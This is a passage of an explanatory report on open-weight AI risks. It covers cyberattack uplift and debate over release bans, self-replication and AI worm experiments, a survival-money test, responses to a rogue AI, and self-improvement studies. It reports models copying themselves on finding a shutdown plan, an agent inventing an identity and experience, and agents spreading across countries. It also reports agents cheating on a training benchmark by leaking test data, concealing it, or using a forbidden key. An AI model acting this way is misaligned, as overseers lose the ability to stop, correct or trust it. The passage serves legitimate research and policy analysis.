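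Mozilla had evidently not removed every flaw that a good open model could use, despite months of work with Mythos Preview. Firefox is also an easy case for defenders, because it updates itself and Mozilla now publishes minor updates weekly. A hospital may have to test an update on specialised equipment before installing it. Suppose an open model catches up with the best closed one after six months, and a software company needs two months to find a flaw and publish the fix. A browser that updates itself gets the fix almost four months before the open model catches up, though it is vulnerable for the few days between the fix's publication and the update's arrival. A hospital that takes another six months to install the fix is protected only two months after the open model catches up.

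Well-funded defenders can still do better. Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed, though iXBT notes a stronger model might succeed. They advise software companies to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and not to publish fixes at the same time for flaws an attacker could combine.

### Would restrictions cost more than they save?

People can accept these risks and still defend open release. UK AISI, which warns about the risks, also lists several benefits. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending private data to anyone. It can adapt the model to its work and rely on it for years, because no company can change or discontinue its copy. Researchers can study the weights directly and do safety research that outsiders can't do on a closed model. The June order strengthens the defenders' case,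 since organisations that had come to depend on Fable 5 were without it for more than two weeks.

The economic benefits of open models are large but hard to measure. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates that open models account for roughly a third of AI use but only 4 per cent of the revenue. Their revenue is low partly because their prices are low, which saves users money. A ban would make many of those users pay more or go without.

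Defenders also use these models against attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated. He argues that developers shouldn't publish models with dangerous abilities, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The same model may therefore be more useful to whoever can put it to use sooner.

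Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in the dispute as well as a safety concern. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many of the views about safety are "very genuinely held", but that cheap open models threaten these companies' business. This is a reason to check their evidence, as with the comparison between GLM-5.3 and Claude, but the Firefox attacks are still real. Despite this interest, Anthropic publicly opposed blanket bans on open models in July, as did the chip maker Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

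A ban would also be hard to enforce. Many of the best open models come from China, so an American or European law against publishing weights wouldn't apply to their developers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. Access to chips may be one of these points, as Z.ai has reportedly delayed some releases because it can't get enough chips. China could affect its own companies more directly. Its commerce ministry proposed in October to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and the draft could also restrict the most advanced language models.

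Restrictions make the most sense for models that can do serious harm beyond what existing open models can do. Banning GLM-5.3 now would mostly take it away from people who obey the law, since criminals with a copy would keep it. But GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, and nobody has yet published a model that can match GPT-6 Astra's attacks on well-protected systems. A developer that builds one can still decide not to publish it.

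## Could a model keep itself running and spread?

A harmful agent is easy to stop if it runs in one place and somebody knows where that is. A developer can cut off a closed model, and a cloud company can switch off a rented server. *On the Loose* points out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face never copied their weights off OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could have stopped them by turning those machines off.

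An agent that survived being cut off would have more time to do damage. To survive, it would need income or another way to pay for its computing, and hardware with enough memory to run its model. It would also need a working copy of its weights and harness on another machine before anyone switched off the original. Researchers call setting up such a copy self-replication. The agent would also have to recover from crashed servers and closed accounts with nobody to restart it.

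An agent with an unlimited budget would not need income at first. But a bank can freeze an account, and police can arrest the person who is paying. If either happened, the agent would have to earn or steal what it needs.

### Earning money to continue

*Asking agents to make money to survive* describes a small experiment from 2026. The experimenter told two agents to make money "by any means necessary" and warned them that they would die if they ran out of tokens. Every $100 they deposited would buy them another million tokens. Both agents had a terminal, a web search tool, email and an empty Bitcoin wallet. One was told it had 10,000 tokens left, and the other had a million. It would have been irresponsible to let them interact with real people, so another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, made up the search results, web pages and emails they received.

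Neither agent earned anything. The one with 10,000 tokens constantly expressed concern about its budget, ruled out anything that would take too long, refused to cheat, and gave up with 418 tokens left. The one with a million tokens explored much more. It set up an account on a site that pays tips in Bitcoin and submitted five answers for a possible $10, but nobody had approved them when the run ended after 50 turns. It was also much less honest. It made up a name, date of birth, address and phone number when a freelance site required its real identity, and it applied for a $120 spreadsheet job with invented experience.

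Two runs are too few to show how much an agent could earn, especially when another model decided whether anyone paid. Both agents also suspected they were in a simulation. When the experimenter added a statement that everything was real, the next agent became more suspicious. The terms were also harsh, since $100 per million tokens is two and a half times the price of output from Claude Fable 5.2.

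A small open-weight model costs much less to run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for one suitable data-centre chip at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. Many people earn that much online, so an agent might too. *On the Loose* predicts that competition between agents for such work would push its price down until it barely covered their computing costs, and that many agents would turn to crime because it pays better.

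An agent could also run on hacked machines, whose owners would pay for the electricity and hardware. The ability to break in and set up a copy would then matter more than the ability to earn money.

### Copying to a machine that is already open

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the copying step by itself (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). They put 32 models, nearly all of them small or medium-sized open-weight ones, into the same simple harness. They asked each system to copy itself to another machine it could already access, without telling it how, and gave it ten attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if both the model and the harness were running on the new machine and answering requests.

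Eleven of the 32 systems that Pan and colleagues tested could copy themselves. Larger models did better, with success rates rising from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. Pan and colleagues also describe runs in which a system working on another task came across a plan to shut it down and copied itself without being asked to. These runs show that this can happen but don't measure how often it would.

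The main result is less alarming than it sounds, because copying files to an accessible machine, installing the missing software and starting a program are routine work for a system administrator. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) used even simpler tasks, such as copying a program into the current folder or scheduling it to restart. Eight models completed 26 of 40 combinations of model and task. The study left out earning money and acquiring hardware because these were too complicated to simulate.

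AISI included those harder parts in RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering four skills: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing the model on new hardware and staying there for a long time. AISI tested five leading models in 2025 and concluded that they didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded on many components of it and were improving quickly.

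The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. That is a generous standard, because a model can meet it with a success rate of only 7 per cent per attempt. RepliBench also tested the four skills separately, so its scores don't show how often a model would complete all four in a row.

### Breaking in first

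In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined hacking and copying in one test. Their agents started on one machine and had to take over another, which ran a web application with one planted flaw. The researchers gave each agent the target's address but didn't tell it what the flaw was. The agent had to find and exploit the flaw, obtain login details, get full control of the machine, install a model and a harness on it, and check that the model answered.

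| Model running the attack | Weights it installed | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
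| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 12 (33%) |

Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These rates leave out refusals, which makes a large difference because Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 times. They are the right rates for this question because an unconstrained model wouldn't refuse.

Breaking in was often easier than making a working copy. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs but produced only six working copies. Most of its other runs failed while it was transferring the weights or getting the copy to respond. Opus 4.6 was much better at these steps, which are mostly ordinary software work.

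Opus and GPT-5.4 installed Qwen because they had no access to their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers. An agent built on a closed model could copy its harness to a thousand machines, but every copy would still depend on the developer's servers to run the model. If the developer blocked the agent, the attack could continue only if the agent had already installed an open-weight model, and it would then be limited to that model's abilities. For the closed model itself to spread, someone would first have to get its weights out of the developer's systems.

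The copies could also make further copies. Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It took over a machine in the United States and started a copy there. That copy took over a machine in Finland, and the copy started in Finland took over one in India. Each target had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it after the third new machine.

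One successful chain proves that this is possible but not that it is reliable. If each step worked a third of the time, with no retries, about one chain in 27 would reach the third machine. In the laboratory version, with the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19 per cent on the first target, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. The targets differed, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean the copies were worse than the original.

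The targets were also much easier than most real servers. They had no defences, and each application stored login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. The prompt named the target, so the agent didn't have to search for one. Every target also had chips that could run the model. Air and colleagues think the biggest obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that are reachable, badly protected and equipped with suitable chips.

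### Which models fit on which machines?

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the graphics chips. The memory it needs is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, commonly two. Users can compress each weight to one byte or half a byte, usually with some loss of quality.

| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | Chips with 80 GB needed |
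|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, compressed | 27 billion | 0.5 | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 2 | 54 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | about 1 | about 120 GB | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 0.5 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These are minimum figures. A model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and running at a good speed takes more chips, so in practice Kimi K3 needs at least 64. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the amount of calculation, but all the weights still have to be available.

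An intruder could therefore run Qwen3.6-27B on one hacked data-centre chip, or a compressed version on a good gaming computer. Kimi K3 would need a cluster of dozens of expensive chips, and the cluster's owner would probably notice somebody else using it. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, copying Qwen3.6-27B (54 GB) takes about seven minutes, while copying Kimi K3 (1.4 TB) takes about three hours. Someone could split a large model across several hacked sites, but the sites would have to exchange data for every token, and losing one could stop the whole model.

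The models that can spread most easily are among the weakest attackers. Kimi K3 completed the attack on AISI's simulated company network in only one in ten attempts, and nearly all the machines it might break into are far too small to run it. GPT-6 Astra is a much better attacker, but its weights aren't public.

This limit is loosening as small models improve. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B produced no working copies in 25 runs. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has the same number of parameters and produced four in 31 runs. An attacker could also avoid putting the whole model on every machine.

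### A worm that shares its model

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. Older worms such as NotPetya carried a fixed set of attacks, which defenders could block once they had identified them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. The team, led from the University of Toronto, kept the worm inside an isolated network and withheld many details of how it works.

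The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one 80 GB chip. Only five of the 33 machines in the test network were meant to have such a chip. The worm's copies on the other machines, which included ordinary servers and small connected devices, carried only the harness and sent requests to a model running elsewhere. A cheap device that could not run the model could therefore still help the worm spread.

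The researchers released the worm 15 times and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it took full control of 23.1 machines per run and got copies of itself working on 20.4 of them. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

Only 44 per cent of individual attacks succeeded, mostly because the model made mistakes in the attack code, but other copies could try the same machine again later. The model also often made errors when writing the installation commands, so the researchers gave the worm special tools for installing itself. With those tools, it installed itself on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over. A few times, it rewrote parts of its own program after a failure, so it had some ability to recover without help.

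The worm could also exploit flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. On three extra machines with such flaws, it read the published descriptions and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A fix for the flaw that NotPetya and the earlier WannaCry worm used had been available for months, but many organisations hadn't installed it. A worm that could attack within days of a flaw's publication would leave them much less time to install a fix.

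The main runs didn't test whether the worm could supply its own computing power. Guan and colleagues had only 30 chips for all their experiments, so every copy of the worm sent its requests to a shared pool. They tested installing the model separately, on machines with real chips, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. The pool may have made the worm spread faster than if it had started with one hacked chip.

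The network was also unusually vulnerable. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had security software. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so a criminal's version might be harder to detect, though it would also face defences that this one didn't.

Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure, because if one machine with a suitable chip disappears, the copies can send their requests to another. This works only while at least one such machine survives. In a network with five of them, defenders who found and switched off all five would leave the other copies without a model, unless those copies could reach a chip somewhere else. Sharing a model lets the worm reach more machines, but it also makes the few that run the model much more important to switch off.

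### How fast could copies multiply?

Palisade made a public simulator to estimate how quickly copies might spread. In its most dramatic result, Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. That is equivalent to doubling about every 53 minutes.

The simulator uses the success rates and copying times from the laboratory and assumes an unlimited supply of targets, all as weak as those in the tests. If the world had only 500 suitable machines, growth at that speed would stop after about eight hours. The figure also seems to assume that every copy attacks as well as Opus. In the experiment, Opus installed Qwen, so later generations would presumably spread at Qwen's much lower rate. Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

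The number of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. A copy that makes one attempt an hour needs about three hours on average to replace itself if 33 per cent of attempts succeed, and about 17 hours if 6 per cent do. If owners remove copies faster than that, the total shrinks, however many there were at the start.

Owners may be much slower to notice a copy. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In that time, a copy with a 6 per cent success rate would make 240 attempts and leave about 14 new copies. But the rate could be far lower against ordinary machines, most of which are secure or have no suitable chip. At one success in 1,000 attempts, each copy would leave an average of 0.24 new copies in ten days, and the worm would die out.

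Nobody has measured this rate on the open internet, and no researcher could do so responsibly. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, an outside expert, O'Reilly, said that malware has copied itself for decades, but as far as he knew, nobody had yet done this in the wild with a language model running on the hacked machine.

### Would better-funded agents crowd them out?

Some sceptics think that self-hosted agents would fail for economic reasons. An agent that funds itself has to rent chips in the same market as large companies, which run better models and pay less for each token. Those companies' customers will probably find any easy ways to make money online first. A model that could have earned a lot when it was the only one available may therefore earn nothing once better models are widespread. *On the Loose* doesn't share the sceptics' conclusion, but its prediction about falling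 pay rests on similar reasoning.

The argument is fairly convincing for an agent that wants to get rich by honest work. It is weaker for an agent that steals its computing power, because that agent doesn't have to outbid anyone. It also matters less if the agent only wants to survive. Many human criminals support themselves without being able to compete with a company like Google. One chip at $48 a day costs about $17,500 a year, which a single successful fraud could cover.

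People who expect such agents to persist also doubt that anyone could keep them away from hardware. Suitable chips are spread around the world in offices, universities and gamers' homes, and some companies rent out servers without asking much about the customer. An operation divided into many small groups, with separate accounts and different methods, could lose several groups and carry on. People who hold this view don't generally claim that such agents would control a large share of the world's computing power.

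An agent could survive on a small scale without doing much damage. To stay hidden, it has to limit its copies, victims and spending. It would also fall behind as defenders moved to newer models, unless it replaced its own. It could do that by downloading a better open-weight model. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them. But the new model would still be trained to refuse harmful requests, and might not continue the attack until a person or the old model removed that training.

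Better-funded competitors would probably take most of the legitimate work and keep the hidden agents small, while a modest number of those agents survived on theft and fraud. The losses they caused might add up to level 3 on the damage scale over time, as losses from many small frauds can. They would need abilities that today's small models haven't shown to do more damage than that.

Whoever releases an agent could change this balance by continuing to fund it. *On the Loose* reports that its author has met people, some of them well-resourced, who intend to release self-sustaining agents as performance art or because they refuse to believe that software can be dangerous. An agent with a rich sponsor wouldn't have to compete for income until the payments stopped.

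### Can anyone switch off every copy?

Once someone finds a copy, the machine's owner can easily stop it by disconnecting the machine, erasing it and fixing the flaw that let the agent in. Copying leaves traces, such as very large file transfers, unfamiliar programs and chips that are busy when nobody should be using them. But a company that works with AI may see large transfers and busy chips every day. Air and colleagues also found that their agents moved the weights in several different ways, so defenders couldn't rely on blocking one method.

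Finding all the copies is much harder. A chain like Palisade's can cross several countries in an afternoon, and police in one country can't simply seize a machine in another. If one copy survives and the flaws it uses are still common, it can start spreading again.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers how governments could respond to a catastrophic threat from an AI that had already spread around the world. It examines three extreme options that a government could in principle use quickly and without waiting for others: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools.

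A nuclear explosion high above the ground can produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area, including those that hospitals, power companies and water suppliers depend on. The pulse could easily do more harm than the AI it was meant to stop. An internet shutdown would interrupt payments and emergency communications. It would stop copies of the AI from reaching new victims but wouldn't erase the ones already running on their own chips, which could start spreading again when the connection came back. Specialised AI tools would do less damage if they worked, but they might have to enter millions of private machines, and somebody would have to make sure they didn't cause new problems.

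None of these makes sense against a worm running on a 27-billion-parameter model. Ordinary measures would work better, such as fixing known flaws quickly, separating parts of a network so that one hacked machine can't reach the rest, and watching the relatively few machines with suitable chips. Guan and colleagues also suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

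Governments would have to know what they were fighting before they chose a response. In a separate exercise, RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. A self-spreading agent might look the same whether a criminal had released it, a state was directing it or a developer had lost control of it, but the right response could be very different.

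*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a more pessimistic exercise in Washington. The players shut down the rogue AI internationally and unplugged its servers, but this took a few months, and by then a copy was hidden on a few computers. They largely agreed afterwards that they had lost. The result depends heavily on the game's assumption that the AI was superintelligent and could outwit everyone looking for it. No model that fits on a few stolen chips today is close to that. But the delay is a realistic problem, since the companies in Air and colleagues' ten-day figure had the easier task of looking for intruders only on their own networks.

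For now, the outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* are more worried about criminals using such agents to automate familiar attacks than about an AI suddenly going out of control. A criminal can also supply much of what the agents lack by paying for the first chips, choosing the targets and restarting the attack when the last copy fails.

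## Could a model retrain itself into something more dangerous?

An agent running on hacked machines can do only as much as its model allows. It could download a better model when somebody publishes one, or try to improve the one it has. If each improved version were also better at making the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, tests of today's models would be a poor guide to the damage they might eventually do.

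### Four things called self-improvement

The cheapest form of self-improvement doesn't change the model's weights. An agent can accomplish more with the same model by keeping notes on what worked, writing a new tool or rewriting part of its harness.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the usual form, a training program goes through examples of good answers and adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely.

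Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own scored attempts instead of on examples. The model tries a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers do this on a very large scale to teach models long tasks such as fixing software.

Training a successor from scratch is the most expensive option. It starts with random weights and an enormous collection of text, and the new model then needs fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

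| Method | Agent running on an open-weight model | Agent running on a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Better notes and harness | Yes | Yes, if it can edit its own files |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, on a copy of its weights | Only through a paid service, if the developer offers one |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning | Yes, with enough chips and suitable tasks | Only as far as the developer's service allows |
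| Successor from scratch | Yes, with enough chips, data and skill | Yes, on the same conditions |

An agent running on an open-weight model retrains a copy of the weights rather than the model it is running on. The original can keep running during training, and the agent can then switch to the copy, or delete it if it turns out worse.

A closed model can't read its own weights, so an agent built on one can't copy them. The agent could upload examples to a fine-tuning service and get access to a private version of the model trained on them. But the developer would keep the new weights and could inspect the examples and close the account. The agent could also train somebody else's open-weight model, which might produce a more dangerous tool but wouldn't change the closed model.

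### What would the training cost?

Running a model usually takes up to two bytes of memory per parameter. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter with a common method. Two bytes store the parameter and two store its gradient, a number that shows which way to change the parameter and how strongly. Four more hold a more precise copy of the parameter, and eight hold running averages of past gradients.

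Training a low-rank adapter takes much less memory than retraining all of a model's weights. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. Suppose one of these, W, has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million weights. The training program leaves W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B with 5,000 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 5,000 columns. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. B and A hold 160,000 numbers in total, or 0.64 per cent of 25 million, and only those numbers need 16 bytes each during training.

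The table applies that proportion to two whole models, assuming that each frozen weight takes two bytes in Qwen3.6-27B and half a byte in Kimi K3.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | Chips with 80 GB | With adapters | Chips with 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (27 billion parameters) | 432 GB | 6 | about 57 GB | 1 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | about 45 TB | 560 | about 1.7 TB | 22 |

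These are minimum figures, because training also needs working memory for the text it processes. At $2 per chip-hour, 560 chips cost about $27,000 a day. The $1 million budget that RAND assumes for a crime syndicate would pay for about five weeks. With adapters, a much smaller group could retrain even Kimi K3, though adapters also limit how much the training can change the model.

Reinforcement learning can cost far more than an estimate based on memory alone, because the model has to make so many attempts. At GLM-5.2's price of about $46 per run, 100,000 attempts to attack AISI's simulated company network would cost about $4.6 million. The model might also learn nothing from them, because GLM-5.2 never completed that attack in AISI's tests, and every attempt would score zero if only complete attacks counted. Rewarding each of the attack's 32 steps would help, but the model would then need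 to practise on many different networks, or it would mostly learn the layout of one.

Training a successor from scratch costs far more. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would then take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the 347 million chip-hours would cost about $700 million, not including failed runs, smaller experiments, data or staff.

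Using fewer chips would make the run longer without lowering its cost. With 10,000 chips, it would take almost four years. The cost is about 70 times RAND's budget for an ordinary operation by a leading state agency, but less than the $1 billion RAND allows for the most ambitious ones. Someone with unlimited money could pay it, but would first have to get 100,000 chips without anyone asking what they were for.

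### Where would the better answers come from?

Suppose a model answers 1,000 hard questions and gets 100 right. If it trains on all 1,000 answers, it mostly reinforces its own mistakes. With a larger budget, it could generate a million answers, but about 900,000 would be wrong. To improve, the model needs a signal that is better than its own usual output, which could come from a textbook, a person, a stronger model or a test that shows which answers work.

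A model can improve itself because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who couldn't make a key can still check whether it opens a lock. If a computer can reliably pick out the right answers among a model's attempts, the model can train on those alone. It should then get similar questions right more often, and may start to solve some that it used to always fail.

The quality of the check strongly affects what the model learns from. Suppose the model produces 1,000 answers, 100 of them right, and grades them itself, accepting 95 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. It keeps 95 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so only 35 per cent of its training material is correct. With a better checker that accepts just 1 per cent of the wrong answers, the figure is 91 per cent. If the model never finds a right answer, even a perfect checker leaves it with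 no training material.

Training on unchecked model output can also make a model narrower. Suppose each document a model writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a particular fact. If the model writes 1,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1,000) that none contains the fact, and a successor trained only on them can't learn it. After many generations, unusual facts and phrasing disappear while common mistakes survive. Adding human-written text, or checking the output against something outside the model, can prevent much of this.

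Programming and much hacking suit self-training because a computer can test the result within seconds. Feedback is slower in biology, and a model trained on a simulation that was wrong about living cells would learn the same error. Persuasion is somewhere in between. AISI and Oxford measured persuasion by paying thousands of people to talk to models, and an agent that practised on simulated people might only learn to persuade the simulation. A model that retrained itself would therefore probably improve most at attacking computers.

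### Early experiments in self-modification

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. The researchers used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and visual puzzles from a collection called ARC, which require working out a rule from a few examples. For each of 11 training puzzles, the model wrote 15 "self-edits", or plans for how to train on that puzzle. The researchers applied each plan to a separate copy of the model and reinforced only the plans that led to a correct answer.

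The model then wrote five plans for each of eight new puzzles. Of these 40 plans, 72.5 per cent led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent for a model that hadn't practised writing plans. Without any training on the puzzles, the model solved none.

The result shows that a model can learn to choose better training for itself, at least in easy conditions. The researchers picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right training, and the puzzle collection supplied the correct answers. The model also had little freedom. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL's plans only produce training data and settings for an update method that people fixed in advance.

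*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits the code of its own harness. Each new version then takes a set of programming tests. The system keeps many versions in an archive and can start the next edit from any of them, because a version with a middling score may still lead to a good one later. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

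That is a big gain without any change to the weights. But the agent couldn't edit the process that chose which version to modify next. A later system, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its own tools while working on a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

A better harness could make an attacker much more dangerous. In the test on a university's network, GPT-5's rank depended heavily on its harness, so an agent that started with a poor harness and wrote a good one might gain as much as it would from a newer model. Improvement would then slow, because no harness can supply a step that the model never gets right.

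### Agents that train small models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do the training themselves. Each agent received a small base model, which had been trained on a large amount of text but not to follow instructions. The agent had ten hours, one data-centre chip and internet access to raise the model's score on one test, but no starter program or training data. The study used four base models and seven tests, on subjects from school arithmetic to health advice, for a total of 28 combinations.

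In one run, Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B, a Google model that initially scored zero on the test, to write short programs. It found a public dataset, removed examples that resembled the test and started training on about 203,000 others. The job timed out after nearly six hours, with nine hours of training left. Opus 4.5 cut the dataset to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and later trained again on 30,000. The final model scored 37.3 per cent. Using Opus 4.5 for the whole run cost $4.62, and renting the chip would have cost up to about $30.

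Later agents did much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results and presents its own harness, which looks up training methods in a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the procedure at a time. The later scores come from a revised test, so small differences from the March results mean little.

| Who or what prepared the base models | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
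| Nobody | 7.5 |
| Nobody, but each question came with a few examples | 18.1 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 (open), ordinary harness | 31.7 |
| GLM-5.2 (open), TrainExplorer harness | 39.0 |
| The base models' own developers | 51.1 |

The second row makes the March results look less impressive. The untrained models scored 18.1 per cent when they were shown a few examples in the question, with no change to their weights. Opus 4.6 had up to ten hours to train them and raised the score to only 23.2 per cent. Rank and colleagues explain that base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format, which is easy to fix. They expected agents to reach about 30 per cent by fixing the format and to need harder methods to go further. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 have now scored somewhat above 30 per cent.

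The agents already beat professional developers at training models for some individual skills. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on a test of giving correct commands to software tools, while Google's own version scored 67 per cent. The agent only had to train for that test, whereas Google also needed its version to chat, write, reason and refuse harmful requests. An attacker may need only one skill too. But the internet has plenty of examples of commands for software tools and far fewer of working attacks on well-protected browsers, so training a model to carry out such attacks may be harder.

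More time didn't always help. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. When given 20 hours, agents often finished before ten, so the researchers abandoned the longer runs. Nearly all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3 per cent of its tasks. A larger budget does little for an agent that keeps repeating the same basic method. TrainExplorer is designed to prevent this. With it, GLM-5.2 changed its approach in 37.5 per cent of cases, compared with 9.5 per cent in an ordinary harness.

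### When the agent cheats on its own exam

Some agents raised their scores without making the model any better. In one batch of runs, a separate model that checked for cheating flagged 23 cases. Opus 4.6, which had the best overall score, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. It copied test questions into its training data and, in one case, renamed functions in a way that hid the copying. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 handed in the developer's finished model instead.

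In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to use an API key to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, when the model it was training was still producing poor text, the agent used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

Cheating like this would be a practical problem for a model that improved itself without supervision. A copy that has memorised the test gets an excellent score but may be worse at everything else. An agent that chose its next version by score alone would pick that copy, and might make the same mistake in the next round. Success in a real attack is harder to fake, because editing a scoring program doesn't get an agent into a hospital's network. But practising on real targets is slow and easy to notice, and practising on a simulated network again relies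 on a score that the agent can manipulate.

### Teaching an open model to train models

The agents in these tests had whatever skill at training models their developers had given them. Gao, Yu and colleagues tried to add that skill to small open-weight models in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026). Their software used papers from leading conferences to build 281 practice tasks, each with a dataset and an automatic score. Stronger models attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept 324 good sessions as examples for the small models.

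Before it was fine-tuned on these sessions, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed at least one valid training run in only 15 of PostTrainBench's 28 combinations. Afterwards it did so in all 28, and its score rose from 13.1 to 30.0 per cent. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 and GLM-5.2 scored 29.5. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is also one of the models that sometimes copied themselves to a hacked machine in Palisade's experiment, so an agent small enough to spread could in principle also have useful training skills.

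Most of the improvement came from how the researchers selected the training examples. They compared three sets of sessions on a shorter version of the test, where 0 means no improvement and 100 means matching the developer's own model. Training on sessions selected only for having produced a better model gave a score of 26.1. Sessions that showed good working habits gave 30.7, and sessions that met both criteria gave 53.3.

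The method left the small model weak at competition mathematics because the stronger models rarely made progress on the hardest mathematical tasks. Their sessions on those tasks didn't pass the checks, so the small model had little to learn from.

Gao and colleagues also didn't have the improved model train its own successor, and they leave that for future work. In their experiment, a small model learned from bigger ones, and people designed the tasks and the checks. If the small model were its own teacher, it would lose its main source of better answers. Even if that worked once, the gains might shrink. If the first round improved a model by 10 per cent and each later round added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 20 per cent. Nobody has published a run of successive generations that would show whether the gains shrink, hold steady or grow.

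### How much research can models already do?

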